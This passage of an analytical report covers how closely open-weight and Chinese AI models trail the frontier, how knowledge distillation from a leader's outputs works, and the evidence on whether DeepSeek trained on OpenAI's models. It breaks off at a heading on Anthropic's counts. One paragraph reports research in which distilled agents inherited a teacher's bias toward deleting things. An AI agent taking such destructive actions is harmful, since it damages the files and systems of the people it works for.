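This example is an illustration, not an estimate. If Epoch AI's open-weight gap of 8 points represents four months of progress, *v* is 2 points a month. If the gap has settled, *k* is 2/8, or 0.25, so followers close a quarter of the gap each month. The half-life is then 0.693/0.25, or about 2.8 months.

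These estimates are sensitive to *v*. At Epoch's longer-run pace of 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, *k* falls to 0.16 and the half-life rises to 4.4 months. An 8-point gap would then equal 6.4 months, close to Epoch's stricter estimate of six.

The table shows each rule's prediction if the leader stops at an 8-point lead, using the original figures and a four-month delay.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap under the fixed-delay rule | Gap under the fixed-share rule |
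|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.1 |

As long as the leader keeps improving at a steady pace, though, both rules give the same result, with the follower always 8 points and four months behind. The follower matches the leader's January model in May, but by then the leader has a model that is 8 points better. Each model's lead is therefore brief, but the leader stays ahead as long as the follower only catches up to its earlier models.

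UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in a 2024 interview that any moat built on closed-source AI would be "short-lived", and that OpenAI's secrecy would not stop others from catching up. He also said that people were wrong to measure China's distance from the United States in years, because the real gap was between imitation and originality. If a moat means a particular level of ability, he has been right about moats so far, but no Chinese model has yet taken the lead on the ECI.

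### What would tell the rules apart

A steady period is useless for this, because the rules agree. They disagree when the leader suddenly jumps or stalls.

Suppose the leader gains an extra 8 points overnight, so the gap goes from 8 to 16. Under the fixed-delay rule, the follower keeps gaining 2 points a month for four months and the gap stays at 16, and then the follower makes the same jump. Under the fixed-share rule, the follower speeds up at once to 4 points a month, then slows down as the gap narrows. After four months the gap is about 11.

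To see the difference, a researcher would need follower scores every few weeks around a large jump, on a scale accurate to a point or two. But followers release a new best model only every few months, and in mid-2026 the uncertainty range on a typical ECI score was about ten points wide. Epoch's new method compares two models directly, which should help.

Two rough historical tests point in different directions. In 2023 and early 2024 the leader barely improved, with GPT-4 Turbo only 1.5 points better than GPT-4 after 13 months. Chinese models closed the gap quickly at first and then more slowly, as the fixed-share rule predicts. The gap fell from 14 points in late September 2023 to 8.5 in November and under 2 the following May. It halved about three times in a little over seven months, which gives a half-life of 2.4 months. The agreement with the illustration is probably luck. A three-point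 error in DeepSeek-V2's score could nearly double the half-life, and Chinese labs that were just getting started in 2023 would have improved fast whatever OpenAI did.

The second half of 2025 fits the fixed-delay rule better. From July to early December, the best Chinese score stayed at about 145 while the American frontier rose from 147 to 154. If the fixed-share rule held, the Chinese labs would have sped up as the gap widened. A fixed delay would explain the stall, because the American frontier had itself been nearly flat between OpenAI's release of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. But the delay also varied, since no Chinese model reached GPT-5's level until GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months later, which is twice the delay in the illustration.

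Neither rule fits the whole record, and no one has measured a half-life for AI leads. The rules are still useful for working out what a given assumption implies.

### Turnover at the top

Headlines about short leads often use a different measure, how long one model stays in first place. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

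These changes took place among American labs, and some within a single lab. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, led for exactly seven weeks, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Pro. Globaia, which counts only changes between labs, finds 12 since GPT-4.

Seven weeks is also almost exactly the 51 days that Cloutier and colleagues found between frontier releases in the latest era. A model now loses first place roughly whenever one of the leaders releases a new model. Short stays at the top therefore mostly reflect frequent releases by closely matched companies, and are weak evidence of how fast the followers are moving. Open-weight models lag by about four months, so a model has usually been out of first place for two months before one of them matches it.

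The "leader" in the equations is the American frontier as a whole, and *v* is the pace of whichever lab is in front. The equations do not describe the contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in which any two of them keep overtaking each other. A buyer who wants the best available model may have to switch suppliers every couple of months. A government that wants to know when a dangerous ability will appear in an open-weight model should look at the follower's lag instead.

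### How the forecasts have done

Dborin's title is a forecast, though not an entirely serious one. The open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and in June 2026 he fitted a line to it that reached zero around December 3, 2026. He then cited the flat average across 18 benchmarks as a reason to doubt the forecast.

The doubt was justified. Raschka's figure for December 3 was three months, which is between the trend line's zero and the average of almost five months. That figure comes from the Progress Index, so it doesn't strictly test either number. But the lag had not closed on the Intelligence Index either. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader in late October, and no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score since. In mid-June yaroslavvb had measured a lag of 3.4 months on that index. The lag seems to have barely moved over the half-year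 in which the trend line was supposed to fall to zero.

A straight line is a poor model of the lag because a falling line continues past zero, and a negative lag would mean that open models were ahead. A follower can take the lead only by out-inventing the leader or by continuing to improve while the leader stalls, and an earlier decline in the lag doesn't show that either is about to happen.

Recent forecasts suggest that the US lead may grow instead. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on November 27 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei's output of AI computing power will fall further as a share of Nvidia's, to perhaps 1% by 2028, if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Liang seems to share the concern.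 In a leaked talk to investors, reported by OODA Loop, he named access to compute as the main gap between China and the United States.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may have an advantage unrelated to chips. They may be able to train their models continuously on feedback from their own users, which would be hard for developers whose models run on other people's machines. The article also warns against assuming that China is sure to catch up, and argues that the long-run result depends more on economics than on ability.

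In terms of the fixed-share rule, these are forecasts that *k* will fall. If it dropped from 0.25 to 0.125 while the leader kept gaining 2 points a month, the steady gap would double to 16 points and the lag to eight months. The gap would take about five and a half months to move halfway to its new level, so controls that took effect in November 2026 might not show clearly in the scores until mid-2027. A nine-month lag would still be within the range seen from 2023 to 2025.

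## What can a follower learn from a leader's outputs?

Ahmed's forecast of a longer Chinese lag rests partly on a crackdown on distillation. A crackdown can slow followers only if their models (the students) learn something useful from the outputs of the leader's model (the teacher). Experiments suggest that a student quickly copies its teacher's style and, if it already knows enough, can get much better at mathematics from a thousand worked solutions. It gains far less general knowledge, though, and imitation alone rarely makes it better than its teacher.

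### Soft targets

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who wanted to replace a large neural network with a small one that costs less to run. They noticed that a trained network gives every possible answer a probability, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. For a photo of a BMW, the network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much smaller one, which is information that an ordinary training label, just the word "BMW", doesn't contain.

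Hinton and his co-authors therefore trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. A network first computes a score *z*ᵢ for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher's scores for the photo are 10, 5 and 0.

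| Class | Score | Ordinary label | Soft target at *T* = 1 | Soft target at *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 1 | 0.99326 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 5 | 0 | 0.00669 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.090 |

An untrained student might give each class a probability of one-third. Training moves each of its scores in proportion to the difference between its own probability and the target. With the ordinary label, the probabilities for "garbage truck" and "carrot" are both 0.333 too high, so training lowers the two scores equally. With the soft target at *T* = 1, the differences are 0.327 and 0.333, so the scores still fall almost equally. At *T* = 5 the differences are 0.089 and 0.243, so training lowers the "carrot" score almost three times as much. The student has then learned from a single photo that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots.

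The student's loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

loss = (1 − *w*) × *T*² × *H*(teacher, student), both at temperature *T*, + *w* × *H*(correct label, student) at temperature 1

The cross-entropy, *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, is smallest for a given *p* when *q* matches *p*. The weight *w* is small, so the student learns mostly from the teacher and a little from the correct labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from the soft targets by a factor of about *T*², and the *T*² in the formula cancels this out.

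Hinton and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then repeated this training with every 3 removed from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, the smaller network recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

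### From probabilities to text

In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples one token. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can read all these probabilities and use Hinton's method. Customers of a closed model usually can't, because the API hides them, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

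Customers see only the tokens the model drew. They can train a student to predict this text, just as in pretraining, by minimizing −log *q* for each token, where *q* is the probability the student gave it. Averaged over enough draws, this loss is the same as the soft-target loss at a temperature of 1. The student can therefore learn the teacher's probabilities from the text, but it needs many draws to do so. In the BMW example, "garbage truck" would come up about once in 150 draws and "carrot" about once in 22,000. Most passages occur only once in the training data, so the student usually gets one draw from each.

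Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* prefers the term "synthetic data" for this looser kind of distillation. Much of it is mundane, such as using a strong model to clean up and rewrite existing training data. To transfer the teacher's abilities more directly, developers mainly do three things:

- They fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers.
- They fine-tune it on the teacher's reasoning traces as well as the answers.
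- They let the student attempt a task and have the teacher grade the attempts, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) shows how one model's grading can help train another. DeepSeek had its own earlier model, V3, compare two answers to the same question four times, with the order shuffled, and kept the pair only if the average scores clearly differed. It then used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model, which scored the new model's answers for helpfulness. A follower could use a rival's model as the grader, since the grader only has to return text. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having used Claude this way.

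### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023 many people believed that training on a leader's answers alone had already closed the gap with the leader. Vicuna's developers reported that their open model, trained on ChatGPT conversations, reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three small models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

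In the first results, about 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they judged the best imitation model at least as good as ChatGPT about 70% of the time. But training on the broad imitation data lowered the imitation models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Imitation data | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
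|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The students had mostly copied its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to ChatGPT's own rate when asked again (83%). The raters saw confident, well-organized answers and often missed the errors.

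The researchers concluded that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them how to use it. If so, a follower would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data. The table also shows that imitation works much better on a narrow task, where the larger student closed seven of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The paper's conclusions have held up better than the claim in its title, because followers soon had much better base models and a much better kind of data.

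### Learning from reasoning traces

DeepSeek taught R1 to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. It then used R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned several smaller models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, on those samples. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The table gives their scores on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school students), MATH-500 (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

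| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
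| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The second-to-last row shows a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's samples. It did much worse on AIME than the distilled model of the same size. This comparison is the best evidence that a follower can gain from someone else's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had done that compute-intensive training on a model with 671 billion parameters, and the distilled model got much of the benefit by training on its solutions.

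*The Distillation Game*, by Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), separates the effect of training on reasoning from that of training on answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The Llama model scored 3.4% on grade-school word problems after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the commercial models' reasoning. A model trained only on final answers learns to answer immediately, and one this small can rarely solve even an easy problem without writing out the steps.

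The reasoning helped much less on harder competition problems, raising scores from 11% with answers alone to between 12% and 16%. The student was probably too weak to follow most of the solutions.

The leading American developers usually hide their models' reasoning traces or show only short summaries, which leaves followers with the final answers, which are less useful than the traces, according to *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

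### A thousand examples can be enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest dataset that would teach a model to reason. They collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across many subjects, favoring those with long traces.

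Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. It raised the model's score on AIME problems from eight out of 30 to 15. When running the fine-tuned model, the researchers also inserted the word "Wait" when it was about to end its reasoning, which often led it to check its work. This raised the score to 17, compared with the teacher's 18.

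The quality of the examples mattered far more than their number. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the best 1,000, while training on a random 1,000 was much worse. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct. The student apparently learned how to work through a long solution, for example by breaking up the problem and checking each step, and even a solution that ends in a mistake can demonstrate this.

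These results fit the 2023 conclusion that fine-tuning brings out what a model learned in pretraining. The Qwen model had already trained on plenty of mathematics and needed to learn how to use it. But a thousand examples did not bring out its full ability, since DeepSeek's student model of the same size, trained on 800 times as much data, solved about 22 of the 30 problems.

Followers can also switch teacher models. For the next version of their model, s1.1, the researchers replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Google had meanwhile started hiding Gemini's traces, probably to prevent distillation, according to Interconnects. R1 is an open-weight model, and anyone can see its reasoning.

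### Teaching a model to act as an agent

An agent's equivalent of a reasoning trace is a trajectory, a record of each action it took and the result. A coding agent's trajectory shows the files it opened, the changes it made and the results of its tests. *SWE-Next* (2026) used trajectories in a typical way. It built tasks from a pool of almost 4,000 software projects, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini solve them, and selected 3,700 trajectories. It then fine-tuned a student model on these using eight Nvidia A100 chips, which a university lab can afford.

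Careful selection also helps here. The usual approach is to keep every trajectory that ends in a working fix, but some of these contain lucky guesses and long detours. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used the known correct fix to work out which facts an agent would have to discover, then built short trajectories in which the agent discovers them. Students trained on only 1,800 of these solved up to 10.8 percentage points more tasks on the first try than students trained in the usual way, and cost about 15% less to run.

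A Chinese open-weight model can also serve as the teacher. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) uses a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters to teach from more than 180,000 tasks. In most of the training data, the agent reads and edits code without running it, so the researchers didn't need to set up a working environment for every project. The follower then trains on a smaller set in which the agent does run the code.

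Students also pick up unwanted habits from their teachers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes agents distilled from a teacher with a bias toward deleting things. Students with eight billion parameters chose deletion 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the baseline. The effect ranged from 9% to 60% across training runs, but it also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

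### The best model may not be the best teacher

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a follower learns most from the strongest model it can access. They had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned five student models on each teacher's solutions separately. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the teachers and two of the students.

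| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 35.2 | 54.1 |

The smaller student learned more from Qwen-3-8B than from the much stronger R1. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS was a poor teacher for both students, and the researchers suspect that its way of reasoning is too unfamiliar to Qwen and Llama models. If they are right, a Chinese lab that distills a closed American model may gain less from it than one would expect from the model's scores.

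Yang and colleagues think that good training text should surprise the student without being alien to it. They measure this for each solution by adding up the ranks of its tokens among the student's own predictions and dividing by the total surprisal, where a token's surprisal is −log of the probability the student gave it. Lower is better. Three invented tokens show how it works:

| Token | Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
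|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already familiar | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| New but plausible | 10% | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Alien | 0.1% | 50 | 6.91 | 7.2 |

The student can learn little from the familiar token, and the alien one is too unfamiliar for it to use. Across the five students, this ratio predicted the teachers' ranking well, with an average correlation of 0.86. A developer can use it to compare teachers without trial training, which saves compute.

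A simpler method is to sample several solutions from one teacher and keep the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. This raised scores by about four points in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), and it works with a teacher accessed through an API. Yang and colleagues found likelihood to be a poor guide, but they were mainly comparing different teachers, and the teacher whose solutions the student predicts best may have little to teach it.

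How a teacher model writes affects how much a student model learns from it, even when the teacher's accuracy is the same. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of one model as teachers. Both scored about 59%, but one had learned to keep its reasoning short. The student scored 59.0% with the wordier teacher and 56.9% with the terse one, presumably because it couldn't fill in the steps the terse teacher left out.

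The best teacher can also depend on the task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a tiny model wrote better summaries after learning from a reasoning model (75.1 versus 71.0) but classified text better after learning from another teacher (66.3 versus 55.3 or 57.8). A developer that wants both skills may need to combine teachers.

Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse for no obvious reason, and describes distillation as a research problem in itself. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, and only then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates differ greatly in strength.

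### What small students lose

The smallest model trained on R1's outputs shows how a narrow test can mislead. With 1.5 billion parameters, it beat GPT-4o on AIME by 29% to 9%. But on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, it scored 34% to GPT-4o's 50%. Its score on MATH-500 was 86% of R1's. On GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, its margin above guessing was only about a fifth of R1's.

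A small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and training it on more good examples doesn't change that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled versions of the larger models, and says they often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge. According to the paper, a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably wouldn't have the same broad abilities.

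This limit matters less for the leading followers than for hobbyists, because Moonshot and DeepSeek train very large models. But even a large student improves most at the tasks in its training data, and if those tasks resemble popular benchmarks, its scores will overstate what it learned. This could be one reason followers do worse on private tests than on public ones.

### Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

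A student model trained only on a teacher's good solutions gets little training in recovering from its own mistakes. During training, each step follows from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it follows from the student's own, including mistakes the teacher rarely made. This problem comes up more often in longer tasks.

Reinforcement learning deals with the problem by training the model on what it actually does. In DeepSeek's version, the model attempts each question 16 times, and a program checks the answers. Each attempt with reward *r* then gets a score, its advantage:

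advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct attempts then get +1.7 and wrong ones −0.6, and training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Distillation can therefore be very useful as a first stage, because a student that can already solve some hard problems will produce correct attempts for training to reinforce.

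In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate the attempts itself, because the training is meant to find which of its own methods work. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute, according to Interconnects. R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A follower can use a rival's model to write the first examples or grade the results, but it needs its own chips to generate attempts on this scale.

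On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student attempts the task, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student therefore gets feedback on every step instead of a single grade at the end. *SWE-OPD* (2026) used this method to improve two coding agents. It worked even when teacher and student came from different companies, as when a DeepSeek model taught Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. A version that used less compute, in which the teacher scored the student's first attempts only once, also helped. The paper cautions that a falling loss did not always mean a better agent.

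This method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it works with an open-weight model but not with an API that returns only text. Followers can use it to learn from one another more easily than from the leader.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

If a student only imitates, its loss is lowest when it matches the teacher exactly, mistakes included. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distillation as limiting how good the student can get, and notes that students can overfit to a particular teacher's flaws. The reasoning experiments are mostly consistent with this. None of R1's students beat R1 on the tests above, and the student scored below its teacher in all 55 of Yang and colleagues' pairings, by about two points in the closest case.

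However, a student as large as its teacher can equal or beat it, according to *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020). A specialist can also beat a generalist at one job. In *Distill Globally, Adapt Locally* (2026), a small model learned from a large one to recommend product upgrades to shoppers. The teacher's recommendations were almost always right, but it missed 39% of the good matches. The student missed only 14% but raised more false alarms, and its combined score was 0.84 to the teacher's 0.75. The paper cautions that this result does not show whether the student is better than large models in general.

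A developer can also train the student on something better than the teacher's average output. If a teacher solves a problem in six of ten attempts and the developer discards the four failures, the student trains only on correct solutions and may become more reliable than the teacher. The developer can also combine the best work of several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for passing a test rather than for matching a teacher. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning to others when it released the students it had trained on R1's outputs, but expected it could improve them substantially.

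Anthropic's own models are probably the most relevant case for the frontier. Interconnects says that a Claude Sonnet model, probably Sonnet 3.5, was for a time better than the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. It argues from this example that a Chinese lab could in principle pass the American frontier while distilling from it, but considers this unlikely.

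The comparison somewhat overstates what followers can do. Anthropic had Opus's weights, so it could read every probability and every hidden reasoning trace, and it could start before the model was public. A rival with an API account gets only the text, after release, and has to supply the base model and the reinforcement learning itself.

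## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's models, and what is known about other firms?

DeepSeek trained on at least some text written by OpenAI's models, since it says its training data included web pages containing such text. Nobody has publicly shown that it deliberately collected OpenAI's outputs to train R1, although a congressional committee and three US security agencies have concluded that it did something similar. There is more detailed evidence that several other Chinese developers used American models heavily, but most of it comes from the companies that own those models.

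An accusation of distillation usually combines four claims: that the developer accessed a rival's model, trained on its outputs, made its own model noticeably better by doing so, and broke a law or a contract. American companies can have good evidence of the access, which they can observe on their own servers, and still be guessing about the training, which happens on servers they can't observe.

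### The accusations of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train. Soon after, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times.

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. DeepSeek released V3, the model that R1 builds on, that December, so the timing is consistent with V3 having been trained on that data. But Microsoft's logs aren't public, and the published description doesn't establish what DeepSeek did with the data.

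Later accounts tend to make the early claims sound firmer than they were. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI and Microsoft claimed outright that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, while Bloomberg describes an investigation into how DeepSeek got its data. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further than either and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models, but he did not publish that evidence.

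In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create R1. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, quoted this finding a year later in his testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). He added that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT, and took this as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. This is weak evidence, because the web was full of ChatGPT's answers by late 2024, and a model trained on enough of them could learn to call itself ChatGPT even if DeepSeek had never queried OpenAI's models.

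### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company says it pretrained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens taken only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

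The paper also describes where R1's reasoning came from. DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without showing it any worked solutions. During this training, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to generate several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, kept the ones that were correct and readable, and used V3 to tidy them up. It trained R1 first on the resulting examples, which it calls cold-start data.

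If this account is true, R1's reasoning came from DeepSeek's own models. Mahmood cites the same paper when he estimates that DeepSeek's researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples" in their first distillation attacks. The paper describes a few thousand samples but gives R1-Zero and V3 as their source.

When *Nature*'s referees raised the matter, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal about as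 convincing as one could expect from any publication.

The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek could have made R1 without OpenAI's reasoning, but they can't show that it did, and DeepSeek has not released the training data needed to check. R1-Zero's success also doesn't rule out that some of its reasoning came from other models, because DeepSeek had already trained the base model on a lot of mathematics and code, including what it calls a "significant volume of reasoning trace data."

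One of DeepSeek's denials concerns reasoning examples and the other concerns pretraining. Neither covers the roughly 200,000 other samples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 for tasks like writing, translation and answering factual questions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of these came from the data used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's outputs in these samples without contradicting either denial, though no public evidence shows that it did.

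### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI had found in an internal review that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek's employees were trying to get around its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI had also seen suspicious activity from other Chinese developers, some university labs and occasionally Russia.

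OpenAI told the committee that Chinese developers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building a competitor through distillation, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). This is a claim about what the outputs would be useful for, not about whether anyone trained on them. OpenAI is well placed to know who was using its service and what they asked, but it would need DeepSeek's training data to know which answers were used to train a model.

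The memo is also mostly about the period after DeepSeek trained the original R1 in 2024. Bloomberg describes it as a warning that DeepSeek was extracting results to train the next generation of R1. If OpenAI is right about 2025 and early 2026, that makes the older suspicion more plausible, but it doesn't settle how DeepSeek trained the original R1. DeepSeek's answers to *Nature*'s referees concern the original model, so they don't address accusations about what the company did later.

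### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most direct accusation on September 8, 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run organized distillation campaigns since at least late 2024 and had used the results to train R1 and V3. They accused five other Chinese companies of doing the same for their own models, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

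Unlike OpenAI's memo, the advisory directly alleges that DeepSeek trained on the outputs. But its findings on DeepSeek list only skills and American models, with no account records, request logs or matching text. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust, and the list of models makes that harder.

The agencies name 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original R1, released in January 2025. The agencies may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3. That would explain only some of the list, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the stated period.

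An error in a public summary doesn't mean the finding behind it is wrong. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek could have used both in time for R1. Still, the advisory doesn't prove how DeepSeek trained the original model.

Most of the skills on the list have little to do with mathematical reasoning. They include legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as a coach or assistant, which are close to the kinds of data that DeepSeek's denials leave out. Both sides may be partly right, because R1 could have learned its mathematics from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, as the company says, and some of its prose from an American model.

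The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The data itself probably cost little. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, the whole set would cost about $172,000, which is 3% of $5.6 million. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the bill would have been $1.7 million. OpenAI or Anthropic spent much more to build the teacher model, and a customer who pays by the token covers only a tiny part of that.

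### Anthropic's counts

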